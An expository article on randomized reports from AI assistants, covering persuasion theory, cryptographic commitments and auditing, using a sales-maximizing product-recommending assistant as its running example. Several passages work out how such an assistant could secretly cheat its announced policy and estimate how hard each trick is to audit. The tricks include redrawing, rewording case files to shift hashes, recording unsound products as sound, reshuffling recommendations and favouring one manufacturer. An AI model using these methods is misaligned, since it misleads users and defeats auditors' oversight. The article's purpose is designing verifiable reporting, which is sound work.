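# Randomized reports from AI systems: how the random draw can be fixed and checked

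## What a random report is, and what a claim of commitment asserts

A random report is a statement whose content depends partly on chance. Economists who study communication describe an exchange between a sender, who knows some fact, called the state, and a receiver, who does not know it and has to act. A reporting policy is an announced rule that gives the probability of each possible report in each possible state. If the policy leaves the choice of report to chance in at least one state, its reports are mixed reports. An AI system that assesses products, loan applications or software for people can be a sender, and its reporting policy can be published. Someone who reads one of its reports may still be unable to tell from the words whether the system drew the report at random, as the policy requires, or chose it because it was convenient.

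### The product example

Suppose an AI assistant assesses products for a user, and 30% of the products are sound. The assistant can tell which ones are sound, but the user knows only the percentage. The assistant reports either "recommended" or "not recommended", and the user accepts a product if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The assistant's only objective is to maximize the number of acceptances, as it might be if a developer had trained it on completed sales.

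With no report the user declines everything, since 30% is below her threshold. If the assistant always reports the truth, she accepts 30% of products. The assistant can do better by recommending every sound product and some of the unsound ones. Let q be the probability that it recommends an unsound product. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommended product is sound is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least one half when 0.7q is at most 0.3, so q can be as high as 3/7. The assistant then recommends 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all products. Out of 1,000 products, it recommends 300 sound and 300 unsound ones, and reports "not recommended" for the other 400, which are all unsound. No policy gets more acceptances, because at least half of the products the user accepts must be sound and only 30% of all products are.

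The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor tries to convince a judge that a defendant is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is exactly indifferent does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters little, since a q slightly below 3/7 would remove the tie and barely lower the conviction rate.

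If the user cares equally about each correct decision, the recommendations don't help her. She would be right 70% of the time if she declined every product. Following the recommendations also makes her right 70% of the time, on the 400 products she declines and 300 of the 600 she accepts. If q were above 3/7, following them would make her right less often than declining everything, so she has good reason to ask whether q is really 3/7.

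The assistant needs a draw, a random number between 0 and 1, to carry out the policy. The draw matters only if the product is unsound, in which case the assistant recommends the product when the draw is below 3/7 (about 0.43).

### Cheap talk

The calculation assumes that the assistant sticks to its policy once it knows the state. Economists call this inability to depart from the announced policy commitment power, and models that grant it to the sender are called Bayesian persuasion. In the older cheap-talk models, which start from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender picks a costless message after seeing the state. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023), a computer-science treatment of the older model, identifies whether the sender can commit as the fundamental difference between the two kinds of model.

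In the product example, suppose the assistant has not committed to a policy and the user trusts its recommendations. The assistant would then gain by recommending the unsound products too, so it would recommend everything. A recommended product would be sound with probability 30%, the same as before any report, and the user would stop listening. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, give the same result for the prosecutor and the judge, where the only equilibrium outcome is that the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. Announcing the 3/7 policy does not help a sender who remains free to ignore it, because the announcement is also cheap talk. Kamenica and Lin prove that for nearly all preferences, with finitely many states and actions, a sender gains from commitment exactly when its best committed policy is random.

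Cheap talk can convey information. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the two sides' interests are partly aligned, and the sender reveals a range that contains the state. The product example is a hard case because the assistant gains from acceptance in both states.

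*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) treats AI advice as cheap talk, on the ground that language models give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. In its experiments, each of eight models saw a number and had an incentive to make the receiver's estimate too high by a known amount. The models typically stated the number plus that amount, which a receiver can simply subtract. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. This is somewhat reassuring about how the models tend to behave, but the game differs from the one considered here, since it has a sliding scale and partly shared interests, and the results don't show that the models can commit to a policy.

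### The five parts of the claim

In the persuasion model, as described in Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019), the sender chooses a policy, the receiver observes it, nature chooses the state, nature chooses the report with the probabilities that the policy prescribes, and the receiver sees the report and acts. The sender controls only the first step. In a deployed assistant, the sender's own software draws the report instead of nature, and the receiver must rely on the sender's account of how it was drawn. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, makes this point about bank stress tests. Publishing the method is not enough, because depositors must also believe that the published result came from it.

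The sentence "I follow this policy" therefore makes five assertions about any given report:

1. The sender fixed the policy before it learned the state.
2. The sender entered the true state.
3. The draw was fair, meaning that every number between 0 and 1 was equally likely and the sender could not steer it.
4. The report follows from the policy, the state and the draw.
5. There was no second draw.

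Suppose the draw for an unsound product is 0.6. The policy recommends unsound products only when the draw is below 3/7, so the report should be "not recommended". An assistant that prefers acceptance could claim afterwards that the policy had always been to recommend 5/7 of unsound products. It could also record the product as sound, replace 0.6 with 0.2, redraw until it gets a number below 3/7, or leave all the inputs unchanged and print "recommended". The user sees "recommended" in every case, but each method leaves different evidence, so a check that catches one may miss the others.

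The timing requirement is that the sender must not be able to fit the policy to the product at hand. Kamenica notes that a school may know its students' abilities before it chooses a grading policy, which does no harm if the student population is large enough for everyone to know the distribution. By the same reasoning, an assistant's developer could look through a large catalogue before settling on 3/7. A related legal idea is procedural regularity, which an abstract reposted by The Living Library explains as making decisions under announced rules and applying them consistently. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk on auditing automated decisions, describes a cryptographic protocol for showing that all decisions came from the same policy.

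Whether the state is entered truthfully is separate from whether the later steps are carried out correctly. If the assistant records an unsound product as sound, the policy recommends it with certainty, even if nothing else goes wrong. In Azar's proposal for stress tests, auditors and supervisors first establish that a bank's figures are true, and cryptography is used only after that. The product example likewise needs a state record, which is a logged statement of the state that the sender fixes before the draw is known, and some outside evidence that the record is correct.

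The effect of redrawing is easy to underestimate because each draw can be fair. If the assistant draws once more whenever the first draw is unfavourable, it fails to recommend an unsound product only when both draws are at or above 3/7. The probability of recommending an unsound product rises from 3/7 to 1 − (4/7)², or about 67%, and a recommended product is then sound only 39% of the time. With up to five draws, a recommended product is sound about 31% of the time, barely above the 30% the user started from. Azar describes a similar problem, in which the sender withholds the report after seeing an unfavourable draw. The reports that reach the receiver are then biased as a collection, even though each one is valid.

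When all the inputs are public, checking that the report follows from them takes one comparison of two numbers. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* distinguishes between knowing a rule and being able to check that officials followed it in a particular case, and notes that the check is trivial if the rule is deterministic and all inputs are public, because anyone can run the rule again. In the product example, the state cannot be public when the user decides. A user who sees "unsound" in the record will decline the product whatever the recommendation, so the mixed report no longer serves its purpose. *Accountable Algorithms* discusses an airport rule of the same form, under which officials search everyone on a secret list and 5% of everyone else. A traveller should be able to confirm that her selection was correct without learning whether it was due to the list or to chance. Cryptographic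 methods make this possible, though in the product example it would be simpler to let an auditor see the state or to disclose it after the user has acted.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a central bank whose report sometimes follows the official rule and sometimes says whatever the leader wants, while the firm that reads it cannot tell which. Suppose the assistant similarly follows the 3/7 policy in 90% of cases and recommends the product regardless of whether it is sound in the other 10%. A recommended product is then sound with probability 0.3/0.64, or 47%, and a user who knows this declines. The best policy leaves her exactly at her threshold, so even occasional cheating is enough to change her decision. The assistant could get her to accept its recommendations again by announcing a stricter rule, with q at about 0.365, but she would have to know how often it cheats.

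### Seeds, hashes, commitments and beacons

Computers usually get random-looking numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. If the generator is a good cryptographic one, no feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness without the seed. Anyone who has the seed can run the program again and recompute a draw, which is not possible with a private coin toss. But recomputing the draw does not show where the seed came from, so a sender that already knows the product is unsound can try seeds until one gives a first draw below 3/7.

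A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of the policy document in January and releases the document in June, any reader can confirm that it is the same document by hashing it and comparing the two strings.

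A cryptographic commitment uses similar means to fix a number while keeping it secret for a time. In a common construction, the sender joins the number to a long random string, hashes the result and publishes the hash. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the number and the string so that others can repeat the hash and compare. The method must be hiding, so that others cannot work out the number from the published hash, and binding, so that the sender cannot open the commitment to a different number. The random string is needed for hiding. If the sender hashed only the word "sound" or "unsound", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

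A commitment binds the sender only once it is published, so it does not stop the sender from searching for a convenient seed beforehand. The draw also needs an input that the sender does not choose. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a version for airport searches, in which the agency commits to a secret number each morning, adds the result of a public dice roll, and opens the commitment in the evening. A public randomness beacon, which is a service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times, can replace the dice. If the sender fixes its state record before the beacon's next value appears, it cannot have chosen the record to suit the draw, provided that the beacon's operator has not leaked the value.

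### Two meanings of commitment

The meanings of "commitment" in economics and cryptography are easy to confuse. In economics, commitment power concerns what the sender can do after it learns the state, while a cryptographic commitment concerns a number that the sender has already published in concealed form. Commitment power does not require cryptography. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to the legal duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and to medical journals that accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients.

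An assistant can also make a cryptographic commitment without having commitment power. Suppose it publishes a commitment to its seed, computes a draw of 0.6 for an unsound product, reports "recommended" against its policy, and refuses to open the commitment when the user asks. The hash is sound and the hidden number has not changed. The refusal gives the user grounds for suspicion, but she has already accepted the product. Unless the assistant loses something by refusing, the commitment has not kept it to its policy.

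## When theory calls for randomness, and how a fixed rule can supply it

To follow the 3/7 policy, the assistant needs both commitment power and a random draw. Kamenica and Lin prove in Theorem 1 that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment is generically valuable if and only if a committed sender values randomization. Commitment is valuable if the sender's best payoff with commitment power is strictly higher than its payoff in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. A committed sender values randomization if its best policy does strictly better than its best partitional policy, meaning the best policy that prescribes a single report in each state.

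"Generically" means that the theorem can fail only by coincidence. The model describes a situation by a table of payoffs, with a number between 0 and 1 for each player, action and state. If these numbers were chosen at random, the theorem would hold with probability one. The exceptions depend on exact ties, such as a receiver who knows the state but is indifferent between two actions. The product example has no such tie, so the theorem applies to it.

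### Why the two needs coincide

In the product example, the truthful policy leaves the user more certain than she needs to be, and the assistant gains by reducing that excess certainty. The general argument is similar. Suppose a partitional policy is the best the sender can do. Generically, the receiver strictly prefers her action after each report, so she would act the same way if the report's meaning changed slightly. If the sender preferred the action that a different report leads to in some state, it could gain by sending that other report in that state with a small probability, and the original policy would not be the best. The sender must therefore like the prescribed report at least as much as any other in every state. It would send the same reports without any commitment power, so commitment has no value.

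For the converse, suppose commitment has no value, so that some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender its best payoff under commitment. In that equilibrium, the sender will send two different reports in the same state only if it is indifferent between them. Generically, no two actions give the sender the same payoff in a state, so both reports must lead to the same action. The sender can then merge them into one, which gives a partitional policy with the same payoff.

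This step assumes that the receiver never chooses at random between two actions after a report. If she did, she would have to be indifferent between them, and so would the sender, since otherwise it would gain if she always broke the tie in its favour. But then the sender could split the report into two that each leave her indifferent, while it prefers one action after the first and the other after the second. If she broke each tie in its favour, the sender would do better than before, so the original equilibrium did not give it the full committed payoff.

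Kamenica and Lin add a third condition, generically equivalent to the other two: every optimal policy includes a report after which the receiver has more than one best action. The user's position at exactly 50% is therefore typical of cases where commitment matters.

### How often commitment matters, and how much

If there are |A| actions, commitment has no value for at least 1/|A|^|A| of all payoff tables, which is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27 for three. As the number of states grows, the share of such tables converges to this minimum, whatever the prior probabilities.

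The fraction comes from simple communication in which the sender requests its favourite action. A request tells the receiver only that the state is one in which the sender likes that action best. By symmetry, each of her |A| actions is equally likely to be her best response, so she is willing to comply with probability 1/|A|. She has to be willing to comply with each of the |A| possible requests, which gives 1/|A|^|A|. The fraction is larger if some action is never the sender's favourite, because she then has fewer requests to comply with. The calculation treats every payoff table as equally likely, so it does not estimate how often real advisers need commitment.

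The receiver may learn nothing even when commitment has no value. If 70% of products were sound instead of 30%, for example, the user would accept every product without advice, so the assistant would get its ideal outcome without telling her anything useful.

Commitment can also help a sender who may not randomize, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose, in the product example, that a regulator requires the assistant to give the same report on every unsound product. The assistant's best policy is then full disclosure, and the user accepts the 30% of products that are sound. Under cheap talk she accepts none. Commitment without randomization thus raises acceptance from zero to 30%, and randomization raises it further to 60%.

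The gain from randomization can be much smaller than the gain from commitment. If the user accepted a product only when it was at least 95% likely to be sound, the assistant could recommend only about 2.3% of unsound products, and acceptance would rise from 30% under full disclosure to 31.6%. A developer might reasonably give up the extra 1.6 percentage points, since an auditor who later learns whether the product was sound can check a truthful policy without knowing anything about a draw. Kamenica and Lin show that the gap between the two gains can be arbitrarily wide in either direction, so commitment is worth a great deal and randomization almost nothing in some situations, while the reverse holds in others.

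*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) considers a receiver who chooses between a safe action and several risky ones, and who takes a risky action only if she is confident enough that it is right. With at least two risky actions and a high enough confidence threshold, the sender's best policy leads to a mixed outcome that is generically inefficient, meaning that a different outcome would benefit one side without hurting the other. If the sender randomizes in two separate states, for example, there are two probabilities to adjust and only two payoffs, so some combined adjustment will usually raise both payoffs, although the receiver might not follow the adjusted reports. The product example avoids this problem because the assistant randomizes between two reports in only one state, so any increase in q hurts a user who follows the recommendations and any decrease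 hurts the assistant.

### When the state itself is varied enough

The assistant needs a random draw partly because there are only two kinds of product. Suppose instead that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the user accepts a product if its expected quality is at least 0.6. Without advice she declines, because the average is 0.5. If the assistant recommends every product with quality above 0.2, the recommended products have an average quality of 0.6, so she accepts them, and they make up 80% of all products. This policy involves no chance, and an auditor who knows each product's quality can check it directly.

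The example illustrates a more general result. If no single state has positive probability and the receiver has finitely many actions, there is always an optimal partitional policy. Kamenica and Lin take this result from Zeng's *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms*, which also considers a sender facing several receivers with private information. Zeng offers the result as a reason why persuasion policies are often deterministic in practice.

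Commitment can still be valuable in these cases. The assistant also has an incentive to recommend products with quality below 0.2, and if it were free to do so, the user would stop following its recommendations. The equivalence in Theorem 1 therefore depends on the number of states being finite.

The sender's gain from randomizing also depends on the receiver having finitely many actions. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver picks a number close to her estimate of the state, and the sender wants that number to exceed the state by more than one half. If she can pick any number between 0 and 1, the sender's best committed policy is to tell the truth, though without commitment it would always claim that the state is 1. If she must choose from a grid of evenly spaced numbers, the sender gains by randomizing, but the gain shrinks as the grid becomes finer. Random reports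 are therefore most useful to the sender when the facts fall into a few categories and the receiver has a few options, such as accepting or declining.

### A random policy as a fixed rule

Even when a policy has to be random, the program that carries it out can be deterministic. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, describe two equivalent ways to represent what a report conveys. One lists the probability of each report in each state. The other adds a variable to the state and divides the enlarged set of possibilities into groups, one for each report. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, let the added variable be a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the state, so a random report becomes a deterministic function of the state and x.

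The construction works for any policy with finitely many reports. For each state, the rule divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the probabilities of the reports. If a policy gives "recommended", "recommended with reservations" and "not recommended" with probabilities 20%, 50% and 30% in some state, the boundaries are at 0.2 and 0.7, and a draw of 0.6 selects "recommended with reservations". In the product example, x is the draw that the assistant compares with 3/7 when a product is unsound.

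Many rules carry out the same policy. The assistant could recommend unsound products when x is at least 4/7, and the probability would still be 3/7. If the developer publishes only the probability, an assistant that draws 0.6 for an unsound product can recommend it and claim afterwards that it was using this second rule. The published policy therefore has to state which draws lead to which report.

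It also has to state which draw belongs to which report, because two reports on the same product can reveal more than either does alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica introduced the explicit x to keep track of this. Suppose two users ask about the same product and compare answers. If the assistant uses the same rule and the same x for both, the second answer adds nothing. If it makes an independent draw for each user, it recommends an unsound product to both with probability 9/49, and a product recommended to both is 70% likely to be sound. If it uses one x but applies the "below 3/7" rule for one user and the "at least 4/7" rule for the other, it never recommends an unsound product to both, so a product recommended to both is certain to be sound. It is simplest to fix one draw per product and use it every time someone asks.

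### The user must not know the draw

Publishing x in advance might seem the easiest way to prevent the assistant from tampering with it. But suppose the user knows both the rule and the draw when she makes her decision. If the draw is below 3/7, the rule recommends every product, so the report is empty and she declines. If the draw is 3/7 or higher, the rule recommends only sound products, so the report reveals the state and she accepts exactly the sound ones. She accepts

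4/7 × 30% ≈ 17%

of all products, compared with 60% when the draw is hidden.

Of 1,000 products, about 429 have draws below 3/7, and the user declines all of them, including 129 sound ones. She accepts the 171 sound products among the other 571. The assistant would do better to ignore the draw and disclose the state, which would bring acceptance back to 30%. No other rule based on a public draw can improve on that, because once the user knows x, any such rule gives a single report in each state, and 30% is the most that any partitional policy can achieve.

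A partial leak can do as much damage. Suppose the user learns only whether the draw is below one half. If it is, the assistant recommends six in seven unsound products, so a recommended product has a one-third chance of being sound, and she declines it. If the draw is one half or higher, the assistant recommends only sound products, and she accepts them. Overall, she accepts 15% of products, less than when she knows the exact draw, because she now also declines sound products with draws between 3/7 and 1/2.

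| What the user has when she decides | Products accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk only | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure of the state | 30% | 100% |
| 3/7 rule, draw hidden | 60% | 70% |
| 3/7 rule, draw known | 17% | 87% |
| 3/7 rule, knows whether the draw is below 1/2 | 15% | 85% |

The last column shows that if the user cares only about deciding correctly, seeing the draw early raises her success rate from 70% to 87%. The assistant would gain from choosing the draw. The draw therefore has to be outside the assistant's control and hidden from the user until she has acted. An auditor needs to see it afterwards, so protocols for such draws fix the number first and reveal it later.

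A model of repeated advice relies on the same timing. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) describe a construction firm that seeks approval for projects from a series of mayors. One project in three is good, a mayor approves a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be good, and the firm wants approval every time. If the firm could commit to a policy, its best choice would be to recommend all the good projects and half of the bad ones. Best and Quigley propose a device called a "Coin and Cup", a random result that the firm sees before it reports and the mayor sees only after she has acted. The firm can recommend bad projects on heads and advise against them on tails. The reports look random to the current mayor, but later mayors can check each one against the coin and the project's outcome. If they observe that outcome without error, a sufficiently patient firm can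 earn as much as it would if it could commit. The device has no effect in a single encounter, where the firm has no future credibility to lose. Best and Quigley note that a cryptographic commitment scheme can replace the cup.

### Private contracts instead of private draws

In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026), the sender commits to payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which an enforcer verifies afterwards. The sender cannot commit to a reporting policy. In one version, it announces a lottery over payment contracts. The sender alone sees which contract the lottery selects, then gives its advice, and the enforcer checks the selection later. Geffner shows that if the sender can promise to burn money, meaning to pay it to an outside party, the best lottery gives the sender the same payoff as ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

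In the product example, suppose a sale is worth $1 to the assistant's developer and the assistant maximizes the developer's income. The lottery selects a contract with no penalty with probability 3/7, and otherwise selects one under which the developer burns $2 whenever the user accepts an unsound product. Under the penalty contract, the assistant recommends only sound products, since selling an unsound one would lose the developer $1. With no penalty, it recommends everything. A user who knows the lottery but not its result sees the same reports as under the 3/7 policy and accepts 60% of products. The developer never burns any money, because the assistant doesn't recommend unsound products when the penalty applies.

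If the user also knew which contract the lottery had selected, she would decline everything under the contract without a penalty and accept only the sound products under the other. Acceptance would again be 4/7 × 30%, or about 17%. Geffner assumes that the result stays private and does not rely on this comparison, but the model supports the same conclusion about the draw: the lottery is public, its result is hidden from the user until she acts, and someone verifies it afterwards. The contract also gives the assistant a reason to follow the policy, which a hidden number alone does not, but it requires an enforcer who can establish whether the product was sound and collect the money.

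### Irrelevant attributes in place of a draw

The number x does not have to come from a random process. Kamenica and Lin apply their theorem to a school that grades students and wants employers to hire them. A student's attribute is relevant if an employer values it or if it affects how much the school gains from placing the student. The school's grading scheme is deterministic, and it is fair if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade. By letting irrelevant attributes affect the grade, the school can produce any grade probabilities it wants among students with the same relevant attributes. Theorem 1 then implies that, generically, the school values commitment to a grading policy if and only if its ideal scheme is unfair.

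The University of Chicago Law School, for example, fixes the share of students who receive each narrow range of grades, and the university's business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. If the model applies, such a rule is evidence that the school's ideal scheme would be unfair, though the school may still grade fairly under the rule it has. For a fixed distribution of grades, Kamenica and Lin can show that the best scheme is unfair if the rule benefits the school and the school gains more from a better placement when the student is stronger. They also point out that a cap may have another purpose, such as restraining professors who give high grades to avoid complaints.

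An assistant could use a product's serial number in the same way, dividing it by seven and recommending an unsound product if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. If serial numbers have nothing to do with quality, this gives the 3/7 policy exactly, and an auditor can repeat the division. But the serial number is usually printed on the box, so a user who knows the rule can work out the draw herself. This does not happen in the grading model, because an employer sees only its own applicant's grade. A manufacturer who knows the rule could also give favourable numbers to its unsound products, which would make the numbers depend on quality.

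A developer might try to avoid these problems by hashing the whole case file, meaning everything the assistant recorded about the product, and converting the hash into a number between 0 and 1. If nobody has tampered with the file, the number behaves like a uniform draw, and an auditor with the file can compute it but a user without the file cannot.

A hash of the file is a weak substitute for a random draw if the assistant can edit the file, because every edit, even an added space, is in effect a new draw. For an unsound product, the assistant needs between two and three versions of the file on average to get a number that leads it to recommend the product, and five versions are enough 94% of the time. A language model can easily produce five harmless rewordings of a paragraph. An auditor who later hashes the final file won't detect this, because the number is correct, the report follows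 from it, and the discarded versions leave no trace in the file. The hash is safer if it covers only fields that someone else fixed before the assistant knew the state, or if the calculation includes a number that the assistant could not predict when it wrote the file.

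## What a record of past reports can and cannot reveal

A single case file may hold no trace of discarded versions, but an auditor can look at many cases together. Users can count how often the assistant recommends products, and they can often compare its recommendations with what they later learn about which products were sound. Neither check needs cryptography. How much each reveals depends on what the assistant gains by departing from its policy and on how many cases the auditor has.

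### Counting the reports

Suppose users see only the share of products that the assistant recommends, which is 60% under the 3/7 policy. They would notice if it recommended everything. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender who can depart from its announced policy in any way that leaves the overall distribution of reports unchanged. A policy is credible if no such departure raises the sender's payoff, given how the receiver responds to each report. Their motivating examples are universities and credit rating agencies, whose overall distributions of grades and ratings are often public, although outsiders can rarely see how any one grade or rating was decided.

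An assistant that has to keep its recommendation rate at 60% can still move recommendations from sound products to an equal number of unsound ones. At the extreme, it recommends no sound products and 6/7 of the unsound ones, which keeps the rate at 0.7 × 6/7 = 60%. A user who continues to accept recommended products would then be right about only 10% of all products, the unsound ones she declines.

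Whether the assistant would do this depends on what each sale is worth to its developer. The table gives the developer's income from 1,000 products, assuming users accept whatever the assistant recommends.

| Commission per sale | 3/7 policy | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for any product | $600 | $600 |
| $1 if sound, $2 if unsound | $900 | $1,200 |
| $2 if sound, $1 if unsound | $900 | $600 |

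The second and third rows restate two examples from Lin and Liu, who use the same 30% and 70%. In one, a used-car dealer sells at a fixed price but would rather keep the good cars. In the other, a school wants employers to hire all its students and gains more when they hire a strong one. The 3/7 policy is credible for the school but not for the dealer.

The dealer cannot sell any cars. If buyers accept after one report, the cars that get that report must be good more often than average. The cars that get some other report must then be good less often than average, and buyers decline those. The dealer gains by swapping good cars from the first group for bad cars from the second. This is true of every informative policy, including full disclosure, so buyers expect the swap and ignore the reports.

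Theorem 1 in Lin and Liu turns this reasoning into a condition on payoffs. Let u(state, action) be the sender's payoff. If users accept some sound products and decline some unsound ones, credibility requires

u(sound, accept) + u(unsound, decline) ≥ u(sound, decline) + u(unsound, accept).

With commissions of $1 and $2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the condition fails. With more states and actions, the sender may also gain by passing actions around a longer cycle of states. The theorem requires that no such cycle raise the sender's total payoff. If the payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the state and a part that depends only on the action, no cycle changes the total, so frequency monitoring gives the sender as much as full commitment would. The simplest case is an assistant that only wants acceptances.

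This is a large improvement on cheap talk, where the same assistant sells nothing. But an assistant in the first row of the table has no reason to follow the policy, because it would earn the same $600 by recommending 600 products at random without assessing any of them. A recommended product would then be sound only 30% of the time. If assessing a product takes even a little computing time, the assistant would do better by recommending at random. A slightly higher commission on sound products would give it a reason to follow the policy, provided that the extra income exceeded the cost of the assessments.

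Lin and Liu prove that an optimal committed policy is always credible when the receiver has only two actions and both sides gain more from acceptance in the better state. This can fail with more actions. In one of their examples, with two states and four actions, the sender's best policy needs two reports that each mix good and bad cases. The sender would gain by moving the good cases from one report to the other, and no credible policy does better than saying nothing.

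Real batches also vary by chance. If the assistant makes an independent draw for each unsound product, the number of recommendations in 1,000 products will fall between about 570 and 630 in 95% of batches. An assistant that aimed for 630 every time would pass a check on any one batch, even though less than 48% of its recommended products would be sound, but the average over many batches would reveal the excess. The finite version of the model in Lin and Liu avoids this problem by setting a quota, such as exactly 600 recommendations per batch. The assistant can then recommend every sound product and fill the remaining places with unsound ones, and it needs no random draw as long as the user cannot tell which unsound products it will pick.

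Someone also has to respond when the frequency is wrong. In Lin and Liu, the receiver treats the reports as uninformative if their distribution differs from the expected one, so the sender gets only the payoff it would get without advice. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) derives the same restriction from a repeated game in which the receiver monitors message frequencies over time. A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can again do as well as under Bayesian persuasion.

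### Learning the states later

If the auditor learns which products were unsound, she can test the 3/7 directly. She counts how many unsound products the assistant recommended and asks whether the number is too high to be chance. Let p₀ = 3/7 be the announced rate and p₁ the true one. The number of unsound cases she needs is approximately

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Here z₁ = 1.645 if she accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest assistant, and z₂ = 0.842 if she wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. The test is one-sided because she worries only about too many recommendations.

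If the assistant recommends 60% of unsound products, she needs about 52 unsound cases. Under the policy, the assistant would recommend about 22 of them, and she would raise the alarm at 29 or more. If the true rate is 45%, she needs about 3,300 cases. That rate is one-eighth as far from the policy's 3/7 as 60% is, and the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so she needs about 64 times as many.

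The smaller departure still matters to the user, because at a rate of 45% a recommended product is sound 48.8% of the time, just below her threshold, so she should decline it. The assistant gains only 1.5 extra acceptances per 100 products. But the auditor needs about 4,700 products to collect 3,300 unsound cases, and by then the assistant has made about 70 more sales than the policy would have given it. No single user is likely to see that many products, so users would have to pool their records.

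Users may learn the state only of the products they accept. The auditor then has to test whether half of the accepted products are sound. If the assistant recommends 60% of unsound products, only 42% of accepted products are sound, and by the same formula she needs about 220 accepted products, or roughly 300 assessed ones. She would need only about 75 assessed products if she learned every state. She can still detect the extreme reshuffle quickly from accepted products alone, because under the 3/7 policy the chance that ten in a row are unsound is less than one in a thousand.

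These tests need outside evidence of whether each product is sound, because the count leaves out any unsound product that the assistant recorded as sound. Such false records would raise the share of products recorded as sound above 30%, but the auditor would again need many cases to notice a small rise.

A correct overall rate can also hide favouritism. Suppose two manufacturers each supply 500 of the 1,000 products, and 30% of each one's products are sound. The assistant recommends all the sound products, six in seven of the first manufacturer's unsound products and none of the second's. That makes 300 of the 700 unsound products, exactly 3/7, and 60% of all products. But a recommended product from the first manufacturer is sound only one-third of the time. An auditor who checks the manufacturers separately will detect the favouritism within about seven of the first one's unsound products.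 However, she has to think of splitting the record by manufacturer, and if she tests 20 irrelevant splits at the 5% level, she should expect about one false alarm.

Keeping an assistant honest through detailed records can also lose it future sales. Suppose each user sees every past report and the state behind it, and the assistant cares about future sales. It will pass up the sale of an unsound product only if recommending that product would lose it at least one sale's worth of later business. An assistant that follows the 3/7 policy also recommends 300 unsound products in 1,000, so it takes that loss 300 times. Its 600 acceptances are then worth no more than 300 sales, which is what it would get by always telling the truth.

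Best and Quigley's coin and cup avoids this problem by letting later users check each draw. In a 2017 version of their paper, they prove that a patient sender without such a device can match the average payoff it would get under commitment only if later receivers observe past states perfectly and the best committed policy prescribes one report in each state. The published version adds that coarse summary statistics of the kind common online can support the committed policy without this loss of payoff. Users who see only a summary can respond to the assistant's rate of unsound recommendations over many products instead of punishing each one. However, a summary for all products together would also conceal the favouritism between manufacturers.

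### Redrawing in private

The earlier calculation for two draws extends to any number. With up to k private draws, the assistant recommends an unsound product with probability 1 − (4/7)ᵏ. The last column of the table applies the sample-size formula to that rate, though the formula is only rough for very small samples.

| Draws allowed | Unsound products recommended | All products recommended | Recommended products that are sound | Unsound cases needed |
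|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 50% | – |
| 2 | 67% | 77% | 39% | 25 |
| 3 | 81% | 87% | 35% | 9 |
| 5 | 94% | 96% | 31% | 4 |

Systematic redrawing is therefore easy to detect. It raises the recommendation rate, and an auditor can tell a rate of 77% from one of 60% with about 46 reports, even without knowing the states. Reshuffling doesn't change the rate, so this test can't detect it.

Occasional redrawing is much harder to detect. Suppose the assistant makes a second draw after only one in ten unfavourable first draws. It recommends 45.3% of unsound products, and the auditor needs about 2,500 unsound cases to distinguish this from the rate without redrawing. A recommended product is sound 48.6% of the time, so users who knew about the redrawing would decline it.

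Even when the test flags the record, the auditor cannot tell a particular user whether her report came from a second draw. To check a single report, the user needs evidence of how it was drawn, which commit-and-reveal protocols can provide. Another approach is to hide the drawn report from the sender, so that it cannot use the result to decide whether to redraw.

Users could also allow for redrawing if they knew how many draws the assistant makes, but they usually don't. If everyone knows that it draws twice, for example, it can use a threshold of about 0.244 instead of 3/7. The chance that at least one of the two draws falls below that threshold is 3/7, so users can accept its recommendations as before.

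### Two results on hidden experiments

Two recent papers study this uncertainty and seem to disagree. In both, the sender can run several experiments, which are tests whose outcomes depend on both the state and chance. The sender then chooses which outcomes to show but cannot forge any. The receiver does not know how many experiments the sender can run.

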